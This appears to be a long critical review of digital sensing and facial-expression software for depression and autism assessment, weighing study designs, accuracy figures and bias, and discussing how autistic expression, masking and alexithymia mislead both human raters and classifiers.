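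Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Apple have collected the most data for comparing people with themselves over time. In *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026) describe 4,539 people who provided up to 12 months of data from an iPhone and an Apple Watch and filled in the PHQ-8 every two weeks. Among those who started with a score of 10 or more, 89% later scored below 10 at least once, with a drop of at least five points. Among those who started below 10, 39% later scored above 10 at least once, with a rise of at least five points. One low score among about 26 questionnaires in a year is weak evidence of recovery, but symptoms clearly change enough for a single reading to mislead.

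Douglas and colleagues report that the method is feasible, not that it is accurate, and say the usefulness of such sensing "has not yet been convincingly demonstrated". Participants who completed the year wore the watch for an average of 21 hours a day. Completion was lowest, at 62%, among those with the most severe symptoms at the start, compared with 80% among those with minimal symptoms.

Liu and colleagues found only two studies on predicting depressive episodes, with a pooled sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 65%. If a system with that specificity checked a healthy person once a week, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and a patient or doctor would soon stop paying attention to them.

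Sensors also have to offer an advantage over questionnaires. In the Digital Mental Health Study, people who completed the year answered 90.5% of the fortnightly PHQ-8 forms, so repeated questionnaires are evidently practical for many people. A watch would add the most information for patients who stop answering the forms but keep wearing the watch.

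## Facial expression software in autism assessment

An autism assessment takes hours of a specialist's time, so software that could do part of it would save far more time than software that replaces a depression questionnaire. Families also wait years for a diagnosis. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reports that 80% of parents of autistic children have concerns about their child's development by age two, while the median age at diagnosis in the United States is between four and five. Families who are poor, rural or from racial minorities wait even longer.

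Specialists are scarce, and many cases are hard to diagnose. *Development and evaluation of robotic detection technology for assessing autism* (Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that one in 31 American eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis and that experienced clinicians are certain of only 60% to 70% of the autism diagnoses they make. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) further complicates diagnosis. According to *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children* (Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026), 40% to 60% of autistic people also have an ADHD diagnosis, which researchers have linked to average delays of 12 to 20 months in recognising autism.

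Whether software would shorten the wait for an autism assessment depends on how clinics use it. A screening tool that flags more toddlers sends more families to the same specialists. A diagnostic aid could shorten the queue if it let general paediatricians settle some cases, but it would have to distinguish autistic children from non-autistic children with language delay, ADHD or anxiety. Many studies compare autistic children with children who have no suspected condition, a much easier distinction to make.

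### From counting smiles to diagnosing autism

Researchers at University Hospital Leipzig tried to automate one small part of the ADOS-2, in which the examiner watches whether a child starts, shares and returns smiles. *Identification of smile events using automated facial expression recognition* (2025) describes the method:

1. An iPad on the wall filmed nine children, aged 5 to 16, during their ADOS-2 sessions. Apple's face-tracking software rated 52 facial movements from 0 to 1, ten times a second.
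2. One of the researchers picked 158 five-second clips that showed either a clear smile or a neutral face.
3. Five people labelled each clip as a smile or not. They agreed closely (kappa 0.91), and a majority vote settled the 16 clips on which they differed.
4. On half of the clips, the researchers looked for the rating of the lip corners that best separated smiles from neutral faces. A threshold of 0.395 separated them perfectly.
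5. They applied this threshold to the other 79 clips. It detected 27 of 28 smiles and wrongly flagged 2 of 51 neutral faces.

That gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 96%, and the software agreed with the human majority about as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappa 0.92).

The researchers acknowledge that the clips were easy, with unambiguous expressions and clearly visible, roughly frontal faces. They cite an earlier test on spontaneous smiles with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 83%, in which covered mouths and yawns caused most of the errors. Small error rates also add up over a session. At a rate of two false alarms in 51 clips, the software would detect about 19 false smiles in 40 minutes if a child never smiled.

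The study provides almost no evidence about autism, because only one of the nine children was later diagnosed with it. The researchers could not check whether autistic children smiled less than the others, and did not try to. They told the raters to count every smile, whether joyful, embarrassed or out of place. This method leaves out information that an ADOS-2 examiner needs, such as whether the child smiled at somebody and whether it was in response to that person's smile. To capture this information, software would have to track the child's gaze and the other person's behaviour as well as the child's mouth.

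In another study that the Leipzig researchers describe, parents and examiners wore glasses with built-in cameras while 61 autistic infants went through an ADOS session. The infants who smiled more while looking at their parents had milder social symptoms. This finding concerns severity among children already known to be autistic, and a shy or unhappy child might also smile little at a stranger.

The Leipzig study is a sound first step towards a measuring instrument, and the researchers claim no more than that. KIZMO and SpeechCare, two companies that developed the software, hope to sell it. If the software works on uncut sessions, it could give examiners a count of smiles to check against their own impression, but someone would still have to show that the count improves diagnoses.

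### Emotion labels and human raters on home videos

In *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, Rasool (2026) tried to classify children as autistic or not from their faces. The study used 100 videos from GuessWhat, a charades game for phones. Half showed autistic children and half showed neurotypical children (those without autism or a similar condition). In the game, a parent holds the phone to their forehead while its front camera films the child acting out prompts such as "happy" or "elephant" (*Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder*, 2024).

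The system's software first assigns each video frame to one of seven emotion categories and gives a probability for its choice. If it cannot label the frame, or the probability is below a set threshold, a vetted crowd worker labels the frame instead. Raising the threshold means crowd workers label more frames. A second model then uses the labels to classify the child.

The AUROC was 0.54 with software labels alone, barely better than guessing, and 0.76 when humans labeled the uncertain frames. If the 100 videos are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about 0.43 to 0.65 and 0.67 to 0.85, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

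At the strictest threshold, 0.9, people labelled 597 of the 1,000 frames. Average sensitivity was 0.66, so the model still missed about a third of the autistic children. At the lowest threshold, 0.1, average sensitivity was 0.51 and varied widely between the five rounds of testing (a standard deviation of 0.24). Performance did not improve steadily as the threshold rose.

Rasool describes the results as exploratory and says that they neither isolate the effect of the human labels nor establish that the method can diagnose anyone. That effect is hard to isolate partly because people both filled in frames that the software could not read and overruled its doubtful guesses. If the seven probabilities for a frame add up to 1, the highest cannot be below 0.14, so at a threshold of 0.1 people only filled in unreadable frames. The rise in sensitivity from 0.51 to 0.66 would then come from replacing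 doubtful guesses, though the results vary so much that it may be partly chance.

The crowd workers' labels may also have reflected more than emotion. Someone who sees a child turned away from the camera may choose a different label from someone who sees only a cropped mouth and eyes. So it is unclear whether better emotion recognition would raise the software's score, especially since people and software often misread autistic expressions.

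A model trained on the GuessWhat collection could also identify autism better than chance by learning to recognise boys. The 688 videos in *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* came from 243 autistic and 42 neurotypical children. Among those whose sex was recorded, 77% of the autistic children were boys, compared with half of the neurotypical children. Using equal numbers of autistic and neurotypical videos does not remove this problem unless the groups also have the same share of boys.

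Human raters seem to do better when they look for behaviour instead of naming emotions. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* summarises earlier work in which people rated home videos of about two minutes. Models built on a few behavioural features classified 89% of the children correctly, or 80% in an independent test. The GuessWhat team hopes eventually to build models that diagnose autism without human assistance, according to *gamifying autism diagnosis and treatment*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. An AUROC of 0.54 suggests that labelling emotions in single frames is a poor basis for such models.

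### When the comparison group is too easy

In *Detecting Autism by Analyzing a Simulated Social Interaction* (2018), Drimalla, Landwehr and colleagues in Potsdam and Berlin describe a test for adults that needs only a screen, a webcam and a microphone. Participants talk with a recording of an actress, who describes her journey to the institute, how she sets a table, and the foods she likes most and least. After each topic, she asks the participant a question and nods as if listening. The favourite food was meant to elicit joy and the least favourite disgust.

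In one study, researchers measured facial action units, gaze and voice in 37 autistic adults and 44 neurotypical ones. They tested each person with a model trained on all the others. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.84.

| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.53 |
| Which action units occurred | 0.58 |
| How strong the action units were | 0.71 |
| Face and gaze together | 0.77 |
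| Voice | 0.78 |
| Everything | 0.84 |

The strength of people's expressions was thus more informative than which expressions they made, and the voice was at least as informative as the face. The test's questions are designed to arouse emotions, but the test doesn't label them.

The participants also filled in the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a short self-report questionnaire, which had an AUROC of 0.99 and misclassified one of the 37 patients. In an earlier study of adults who had come to a diagnostic clinic, its AUROC was only 0.78.

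Drimalla and colleagues convincingly explain the gap. They had excluded from the neurotypical group anyone with a history of psychological, psychiatric or neurological treatment. People with social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder or schizophrenia also score high on the questionnaire, and many people who come to a clinic suspecting they are autistic have one of these conditions. In one clinical study, 64% of the people who turned out not to be autistic had screened positive on the questionnaire.

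The simulated conversation test used the same easy comparison group, so its 0.84 is probably also too high, by an unknown amount. The test might hold up better than the questionnaire because it doesn't depend on people's insight into themselves. But depression can also flatten the voice and face, so the test could misclassify it as autism. Drimalla and colleagues called for a study of people with suspected autism, which would answer these questions.

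In a later study, So and colleagues tested HUMANE, a 25-centimetre robot that tells stories to children and monitors them with a camera. In one session, the robot asks the child to look at it whenever they have looked away for five seconds. In another, it asks the child to sit properly. The study measures autism by the number of these prompts and the total time the child spends looking away or sitting improperly. The robot does not analyse facial expressions.

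The 119 children, aged three to six, included 43 with a diagnosis, 35 with suspected autism and 41 whose parents had no concerns. All had an ADOS-2 assessment, and the researchers counted a severity score of 4 or more as autism.

| Children with at least this many prompts count as flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 prompts about gaze | 58% | 85% |
| 3 prompts about posture | 68% | 72% |
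| 6 prompts in total | 81% | 89% |

Combining two behaviours clearly helped. The researchers had also derived the thresholds from an earlier study, which guards against tuning them to these children.

Including children with suspected autism did little to make the test more realistic. All 43 diagnosed children scored at least 6 on the ADOS-2, and all 41 children without concerns scored 3 or less. Since 46 children fell below the cut-off, only five of them can have come from the suspected group. The specificity of 89% is therefore based almost entirely on children whose parents had noticed nothing unusual, and is very weak evidence of how often the robot would wrongly flag a child who has been referred but isn't autistic.

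Restless children may be a particular problem for the software. The study describes the second session as detecting repetitive movements such as hand-flapping and rocking, but when human raters checked the software, they coded only whether the child had moved out of the starting position. A four-year-old who was bored or had ADHD could get many prompts to sit properly without making any repetitive movements.

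The robot's results also depended heavily on the reference standard. In the earlier study, with 199 children, the gaze measures had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 96% against a parent questionnaire. The same measures detected only 58% to 62% of the children classified as autistic by the ADOS-2. Four of the eight authors work for NEC, whose face recognition software the robot uses.

### SenseToKnow and children with other difficulties

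SenseToKnow, an app developed at Duke University, has gone through more demanding tests. A toddler sits on a parent's lap and watches short films on a tablet while its camera records the child's face. During the films, somebody behind the child calls their name three times. The child then pops bubbles on the screen. The session takes about ten minutes. The app computes 23 measures of gaze, head movement, response to name, blinking, touch and facial movement.

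*Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) uses a facial measure that captures how unpredictably the eyebrows and mouth move over time, without emotion labels. A classifier trained on still photographs could not detect this. On its own, the facial measure reached an AUROC of 0.76, lower than gaze (0.78), time spent facing the screen (0.84) and head movement (0.86).

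The researchers recruited 475 toddlers at routine check-ups in four clinics. Of these, 49 were diagnosed with autism and 98 had developmental or language delay without autism, so the researchers could compare autistic toddlers with different groups.

| Autistic toddlers compared with | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 328 neurotypical toddlers | 0.90 | 88% | 81% |
| All 426 non-autistic toddlers | 0.86 | 82% | 81% |
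| 98 toddlers with delays | 0.83 | 80% | 75% |

Accuracy falls only slightly as the comparison gets harder. The AUROC of 0.83 for distinguishing autistic toddlers from delayed toddlers is among the most encouraging results for any of these tools. But it comes from cross-validation within a single health system, and Perochon and colleagues note that differences in language ability between the two groups may have inflated it.

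The app gave no conclusive result for 66 of the 377 autistic and neurotypical toddlers, or about 18%. The researchers had trained its model 1,000 times on different splits of the data and counted a result as conclusive if at least 80% of the runs agreed. The headline accuracy figures include the toddlers without a conclusive result.

As a screening tool, SenseToKnow would compete with the M-CHAT, a questionnaire that American parents commonly fill in at the 18- or 24-month check-up. Perochon and colleagues compare the app's positive predictive value of 40.6% with 14.6% for the M-CHAT in a study of more than 25,000 children. The comparison favors the app because autism was much more common in the app study than in the general population. When the researchers assume a rate of 2%, the app's value falls to 8.8%. The table applies the published error rates to 10,000 toddlers, 200 of them autistic.

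| | M-CHAT in ordinary practice | App | App and M-CHAT combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic toddlers flagged | 78 | 176 | 184 |
| Other toddlers flagged | 490 | 1,882 | 774 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 9% | 19% |

The app would find more than twice as many autistic toddlers as the questionnaire, but it would also raise almost four times as many false alarms. In a region where families already wait a year for a specialist, making more than 2,000 referrals instead of 568 could do real harm.

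The combination looks best, but the study design makes it look better than it is. Children with a positive M-CHAT automatically received a full assessment. For most children with a negative one, the researchers instead relied on medical records up to the age of four to identify autism. Autistic children missed by both the questionnaire and their doctors would therefore count as neurotypical.

The app also gave false positives more often for Black toddlers than for white toddlers. Specificity was 83% among white toddlers and 54% among Black toddlers, so the app wrongly flagged 13 of the 28 neurotypical Black children. With so few children, the true specificity for Black toddlers could be anywhere from about 34% to 73%, but even 73% is below the figure for white toddlers. The study's abstract reports that sensitivity was similar across groups but omits the difference in specificity.

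Lord and Wilson raised another objection in a commentary on the app. They suspected that such tools detect developmental differences in general instead of autism. Aikat and colleagues addressed this by testing the app on 183 children aged three to eight: 53 with autism, 48 with ADHD, 41 with both and 41 with neither. After correction for multiple comparisons, autism was associated with 21 of the 23 measures and ADHD with none.

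This is good evidence against the broadest form of the objection, but weaker evidence that the measures are specific to autism, because the groups also differed in developmental level. The average developmental quotient, a score similar to IQ, was 83 in the autism group and 108 in the ADHD group, and the researchers adjusted their comparisons only for age.

Clinicians often need to determine whether a child with ADHD is also autistic, and facial movement was less useful for this than the other signals. Head movement and gaze while watching films of people differed between children with ADHD alone and those with both conditions, but none of the four facial measures did. The facial measures did separate children with autism alone from those with ADHD alone, but clinicians would also need help with the overlapping cases, where a missed diagnosis is more likely.

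The title of Princeton Engineering's news article *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) overstates the findings of Aikat and colleagues, who found differences between group averages. They say they did not design the study to diagnose individual children and that whether the app can do so remains an open question.

### The products that US regulators have authorised

By mid-May 2026, the FDA had authorised two product families as aids to diagnosing autism, according to *Digital mental health*, a 2026 review by Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues. Neither works by labelling facial emotions, and SenseToKnow is not one of them.

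| | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint |
|---|---|---|
| First authorised | 2021 | 2022 |
| Ages | 18 months to 5 years | 16 to 30 months at first, now 16 months through 7 years |
| Information used | Home videos and questionnaires for parents and clinicians | Where the child looks while watching videos of social scenes |
| Possible results | Autism, no autism or indeterminate | A diagnosis and three severity scores |

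Canvas Dx received authorisation through the De Novo pathway, which Kintsugi had hoped to use for its voice test. EarliPoint received 510(k) clearance, for which a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Albitar and colleagues stress that 510(k) clearance doesn't necessarily require direct evidence that a product works in the clinic, and advise clinicians to treat authorisation as permission to sell the product.

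Substantial evidence supports EarliPoint. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* describes two studies with a total of 1,089 toddlers. Sensitivity was 82% and specificity 90% in the first study, compared with 81% and 82% in the second. In the pivotal study of 475 children at six US sites, sensitivity was 71% and specificity 81%.

The FDA first cleared EarliPoint only for specialised developmental disability centres. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026) page, which reproduces the regulatory record, shows that the March 2026 clearance covers children about whom a parent, caregiver or clinician already has concerns, the group for whom a diagnostic aid is most useful. If half of these children are autistic and the pivotal study's figures hold, about 79% of EarliPoint's positive results would be correct, but 26% of the children with a negative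 result would be autistic. A clinician therefore could not safely end an assessment on the basis of a negative result alone.

Canvas Dx avoids many such errors by often giving no definite result. *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours*, a review of the field, describes how the software sorts children into autistic, not autistic and indeterminate. In the trial that supported its authorisation, Megerian and colleagues tested 425 children whose parents or doctors had concerns about their development, so the non-autistic children were a realistic comparison group. Among the children who got a definite result, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 79%. Only 32% got one, and the other 68% would still have needed a specialist.

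## How people and software misread autistic expression

Developers often train emotion recognition software on pictures of non-autistic adults, so it may not work well on autistic faces. In 2020, Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues tested four commercial classifiers on autistic children (*The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism*).

The researchers used 46 videos of 21 children playing the same charades game as in the home-video study. The children were seven years old on average, and 18 were boys. Two people labelled the emotion in two frames from every second of video. The table shows how often each classifier gave the label both people agreed on.

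| Label from both people | Frames | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Sighthound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,393 | 49% | – | 53% | 65% |
| Happy | 864 | 82% | 78% | 80% | 63% |
| Surprised | 165 | 57% | 56% | 48% | 55% |
| Disgusted | 69 | 6% | – | 0% | 14% |
| Sad | 60 | 32% | 17% | 33% | 22% |
| Angry | 51 | 6% | 12% | 6% | 12% |

Sighthound's classifier had the best overall accuracy, at 60%, but labeling every frame neutral would have been 54% accurate. Google's classifier had no "neutral" or "disgusted" label. The classifiers did worst on negative emotions, the ones a clinician would most want to know about.

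The test was too easy in one way, since the researchers discarded 718 frames on which the two people disagreed. These made up more than a fifth of the frames that both could label, and probably included the most ambiguous expressions. The test was strict in another way, because an answer counted as wrong if the classifier gave no emotion a probability above 70%. Kalantarian and colleagues had no non-autistic children for comparison, so their study shows that the classifiers failed on these children but not how much autism contributed. Some of the errors may have come from the children's age, their play-acting or hands in front of their faces.

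In a more recent test, software that analyses only faces did even worse. Kiejdo, Depka Prądzinska and Zawadzka (2025), in *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals*, used recordings of autistic children aged 12 or younger playing with a robot. Three students labelled the children's emotions second by second. FaceReader, a commercial program, agreed with the majority label 40% of the time. Its accuracy averaged over the six emotions was 18%, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

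The researchers then added skin conductance, temperature and heart rate from a wristband and trained a combined system on some of the autistic children. It was 68% accurate on the others, or 64% when each emotion was given equal weight. That is a large improvement, but some emotions were very rare, which makes the 64% less reliable. The published results for disgust (two-thirds right, one-third mistaken for happiness) could come from as few as three labelled moments. The system also had to choose one of the six emotions every time, even when a child showed none of them.

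The evidence on voices is less direct. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested speech emotion models in 21 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points on speakers who were not in the training data. A model that relies on the habits of particular speakers will probably also do badly on an unusual voice, though the study was not about autism. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites earlier work warning that diagnostic voice software may classify autistic speech as "monotonous".

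### How autistic expression differs

In 2018, researchers pooled 67 comparisons and found that autistic people's facial expressions differed from those of other participants by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Autistic people made facial expressions less often and for less time, and they mimicked other people's expressions less. Observers judged autistic people's expressions to be less accurate and lower in quality, but the expressions were not less intense on average.

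With a difference of 0.48 standard deviations, the two groups still overlap a lot. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen autistic person would score lower than a randomly chosen non-autistic person about 63% of the time. Many autistic people are therefore more expressive than the average non-autistic person.

Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, looked for the facial movements behind such differences. They used an iPhone to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness, in silence and while saying a set sentence. They transferred every recording to the same animated face so that differences in face shape could not affect the results. They also adjusted for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings.

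Autistic participants showed anger more with the mouth and less with the eyebrows. Their smiles were less pronounced and involved the eyes less. When expressing sadness, they tended to raise the upper lip more. The groups differed most in how they expressed happiness. At the peak of the silent expression, 20 of the 44 movements the software tracked differed for happiness, compared with two for anger and one for sadness.

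This could be a problem for the Leipzig smile detector, which also relies on Apple's face tracking and counts a smile when the lip corners pass a fixed threshold. If autistic children also smile less broadly, the detector will miss more of their smiles, and the examiner will underestimate how often they smiled.

Keating and colleagues studied only posed expressions. They cite evidence that observers find autistic people's happy expressions harder to recognise when posed but not when spontaneous. The pooled comparisons show the opposite pattern, with larger differences when researchers elicited expressions without telling participants. It is therefore unclear how far the results for posed faces apply to a patient talking to a doctor.

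For human observers too, the gap in recognition between autistic and non-autistic faces is largest for happiness. In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015) photographed 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing six emotions, then asked 13 non-autistic and 14 autistic viewers to identify the emotion in each picture. The table gives the share of correct answers for the basic condition, in which people posed each emotion as well as they could.

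| Posed emotion | Non-autistic viewers, non-autistic faces | Non-autistic viewers, autistic faces | Autistic viewers, non-autistic faces | Autistic viewers, autistic faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 88% | 67% | 90% | 77% |
| Sadness | 44% | 52% | 49% | 57% |
| Surprise | 44% | 46% | 41% | 44% |
| Fear | 28% | 36% | 24% | 25% |
| Disgust | 53% | 51% | 47% | 46% |
| Anger | 57% | 51% | 31% | 34% |

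Brewer and colleagues conclude that both autistic and non-autistic viewers recognised autistic expressions less well than non-autistic ones. In the basic condition, however, the gap comes mostly from happiness. Both groups recognised sadness better on autistic faces, and over all six emotions the gap is only about two percentage points for non-autistic viewers and nothing for autistic ones. These results do not support the popular idea that autistic faces are generally unreadable.

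*Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful facial expressions* reports on recordings of 36 autistic and 157 other children producing expressions on request. Software classifiers often mistook anger for happiness in the autistic group, and they needed more points on the face to perform best with this group.

### Masking and alexithymia

Masking means changing one's behaviour to hide autistic traits, for instance by forcing eye contact or smiling when other people expect it. A masked expression reflects what someone has learned to show, which may have little to do with how they feel. Ellenberg and Krug (2025), in *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking*, cite research linking masking to exhaustion and threats to people's sense of self. Software that has learned to associate smiles with well-being would count a masked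 smile as evidence of well-being, even though the effort of masking can wear the person out.

A person who masks may still know exactly how they feel and say so on a questionnaire. But someone with alexithymia may notice a tight chest or a loss of energy without recognising it as fear or sadness, and so sincerely deny feeling down. Brewer and colleagues cite estimates that about half of autistic people have severe alexithymia. In Keating and colleagues' study, autistic participants averaged 62 on an alexithymia scale that runs from 20 to 100, compared with 43 for non-autistic participants.

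Alexithymia also seems to affect facial expressions. Keating and colleagues found that people with more alexithymia smiled more while posing anger and frowned more while posing happiness, at least when they were speaking. An exploratory analysis linked these less distinct expressions to alexithymia but not to autism. In *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder*, Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016) used software to measure children's spontaneous facial reactions to emotional videos. Children with more alexithymic traits produced fewer expressions, but autistic traits made no difference once the researchers accounted for alexithymia.

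The two studies' results differ on whether autism has an effect apart from that of alexithymia. Keating and colleagues still found differences between autistic and non-autistic adults after adjusting for alexithymia. The studies measured different things in different age groups, so both could be right. Two autistic patients may differ greatly in how well their faces and their own accounts reflect their feelings, depending partly on alexithymia, which autism assessments aren't designed to measure.

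A flat expression is also poor evidence that a person feels little emotion. *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* found that, after accounting for alexithymia, autistic and non-autistic adults did not differ in how consistent their emotional experiences were or how clearly they distinguished between emotions.

### The double empathy problem

For decades, psychologists mostly attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a lack of empathy in the autistic person. In 2012, the autistic scholar Damian Milton proposed that each group misreads the other, because people with very different ways of experiencing the world struggle to understand each other. He called this the "double empathy problem". *The social self* quotes a later definition of his, which describes a breakdown in mutual understanding "that can happen between any two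 people" but is more likely between people of very different dispositions.

Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, found that people judged sadness and happiness somewhat less accurately in autistic narrators than in non-autistic ones. They asked 81 people from the general population to watch videos of people recalling emotional events and to rate continuously how strongly each narrator felt while speaking. For sadness, the average correlation between these ratings and the narrators' own was 0.91 with non-autistic narrators and 0.86 with autistic ones. For happiness, it was 0.87 and 0.78. They found no significant difference for anger, fear or neutral stories.

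These gaps are small, and viewers followed the autistic narrators' feelings well. The study also had only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators, so one narrator who was unusually hard to read could have produced the whole difference.

Rum, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, ran a similar test with ten storytellers, 141 autistic raters and 94 non-autistic ones. The non-autistic raters believed they had empathised more, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, or between ratings of autistic and non-autistic storytellers. Autistic raters seemed slightly better at reading other autistic people, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

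The storytellers varied enormously, as the study's supplementary materials show. The average correlations between the raters' judgments and the storytellers' own ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant they felt were:

- **Autistic storytellers:** 0.78, 0.70, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.49
- **Non-autistic storytellers:** 0.63, 0.52, 0.48, 0.43 and 0.04

The two storytellers who were easiest to read were autistic, and so was the hardest. The correlation for the hardest was −0.49, which means that raters tended to think this person was feeling better when the person in fact felt worse. Accuracy depended far more on the storyteller than on the rater. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between storytellers account for about 75% of the variation in accuracy not explained by group, and differences between raters for about 2%. Five storytellers per group are too few to rule out a real average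 difference in how easy autistic and non-autistic people are to read.

The evidence that autistic people feel more comfortable with each other is stronger. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (Foster, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025), 143 adults built towers in groups of four. All-autistic groups found the task more enjoyable and friendly than mixed groups did, and autistic participants reported less rapport with non-autistic people. The signals of rapport may differ too. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, better rapport goes with more eye contact and more listening signals such as "mm-hm" between non-autistic people, but with less of both between autistic people. Software that treats eye contact as a sign of engagement would therefore mistake good rapport between autistic people for disengagement.

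People can feel comfortable with someone and still misread them. In Brewer and colleagues' study, autistic viewers did better than non-autistic viewers on some autistic expressions and worse on others. *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026) tested 106 adults, 55 of them autistic, and did not find the advantage that the researchers had predicted for the autistic participants. Mutual misunderstanding is a reasonable explanation for many awkward conversations, but there is little evidence that autistic people share a set of facial expressions that only they can read.

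### What follows for training labels

An emotion classifier trained on labels from non-autistic raters can learn, at best, how autistic people look to non-autistic observers. *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults* found that FaceReader recognised emotions about as well as non-autistic participants did, and warned against treating its output as an objective measure.

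Adding raters does not remove an error they share. In Kalantarian and colleagues' study, the two people who labelled the frames agreed well (kappa 0.74), but both could have made the same mistake about a child. A majority vote among three students has the same weakness. Most raters would have agreed on labels that pointed in the wrong direction for the storyteller whose correlation was −0.49. A model that reproduced those labels would score well when tested against them, even though it misread the person.

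Employing autistic raters seems fair, and they might catch some mistakes. But the results from Brewer and colleagues and from Rum and colleagues suggest that the gain in accuracy would be small.

Researchers can instead ask the people in the recordings what they felt, as Rum and colleagues did. This works for people who mask their feelings but can describe them, and less well for people with alexithymia, who may misidentify what they felt or be unable to name it. Because alexithymia is common among autistic people, researchers would need to measure it and report accuracy separately for those who have it.

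### An autistic adult assessed for depression

Suppose a 35-year-old autistic man sees his doctor because he is sleeping badly. He has always spoken in a flat voice, moved his face little and answered slowly. The doctor uses software that scores the man's voice and face for signs of depression.

Nearly everything the software measures will count as evidence that he is depressed, including his flat pitch, still face and slow answers. Slow answers were the most important feature in Estevez and colleagues' model. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* found that autistic people also leave longer silences when talking to each other, though pairs varied considerably. The man is talking to a doctor who may not be autistic, so the pattern may be different, but a slow answer is still ambiguous. If he isn't depressed, the software could easily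 flag him because of how he has always behaved.

If an autistic patient whose face hardly moves is depressed, the software might flag him because of his usual expression rather than his depression. His face has little room to move less, so his scores might be much the same as when he is well. After a few false alarms, his doctor may reasonably ignore the next one. Raising the threshold for autistic patients would reduce false alarms, but the software would also miss more of those who are depressed.

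Another autistic patient might have learned to smile and vary her voice in appointments, so the software could give her a low depression score even though she is severely depressed. An emotion-first system could fail with both patients by labelling his face "neutral" and hers "happy".

A simple calculation shows the possible size of these errors. Suppose the tool flags 75% of non-autistic people with depression and 20% of those without it, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. Suppose also that a flat manner raises a person's score by 0.48 standard deviations, the average difference in the pooled studies of facial expression, and that masking lowers it by the same amount. Both shifts are assumptions, because the pooled studies did not measure scores on a depression tool.

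| Patients | Depressed people flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 75% | 20% |
| Autistic, flat manner, depression has its usual effect on the score | 88% | 36% |
| Autistic, flat manner, depression has half its usual effect | 65% | 36% |
| Autistic, masking, depression has its usual effect | 58% | 9% |

The same tool could nearly double the false alarms in one group of autistic people and miss over 40% of the depressed people in another. If researchers tested it on both groups together, the errors would partly cancel out, and the average might look acceptable.

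Finding out what happens in practice would require a study of autistic adults with and without depression, diagnosed by clinicians who know both conditions well. Kintsugi's published accuracy figures for its voice test are split by sex and age, and they don't show how well the test would work on autistic patients. Such a study is needed because autistic people often have symptoms of depression. The autistic participants in *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults* had more of these symptoms than the comparison group, so a tool designed to detect autism could partly be detecting depression.

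Giving the man a PHQ-9 would help if he can describe his feelings, but if he has alexithymia, he may underrate low mood. The questionnaire also asks about sleep, appetite, concentration and whether other people could have noticed him moving or speaking slowly. A man who has always slept badly and spoken slowly might score points for these lifelong traits unless he compares the past two weeks with what is normal for him.

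A doctor assessing an autistic man for depression could ask about changes in his behaviour. If he has stopped doing something he has loved for years, or his sister says he no longer answers her messages, the doctor has evidence that does not depend on interpreting his face or voice. Missing his depression could be very serious. Medical Xpress (2024) cites estimates that between 11% and 66% of autistic adults think about suicide during their lives, and that up to 35% plan or attempt it. Even the lowest estimate is worrying, though the wide range shows how uncertain the figures are.

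### Would clinicians or retrained software do better?

Developers can fairly reply that clinicians make the same mistakes. Cheang and colleagues describe a survey of autistic adults who had sought help for their mental health. Many said that professionals did not understand how autistic people show their feelings and had turned them away because they seemed to be coping. Respondents linked the lack of suitable support to self-injury and suicidal thoughts. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* argues that services misread autistic people when they expect engagement to look like eye contact, warmth and easy conversation.

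Software might have an advantage, because researchers can measure its errors on thousands of recordings and correct them, which is hard to do with thousands of clinicians. But a clinician who is unsure can ask the patient whether they usually talk this way. Software that only scores the recording can't do that, and it could repeat one systematic error in every clinic that buys it. If the clinician and the software both mistake a flat voice for a sign of depression, the software's result will make the clinician more confident in the error.

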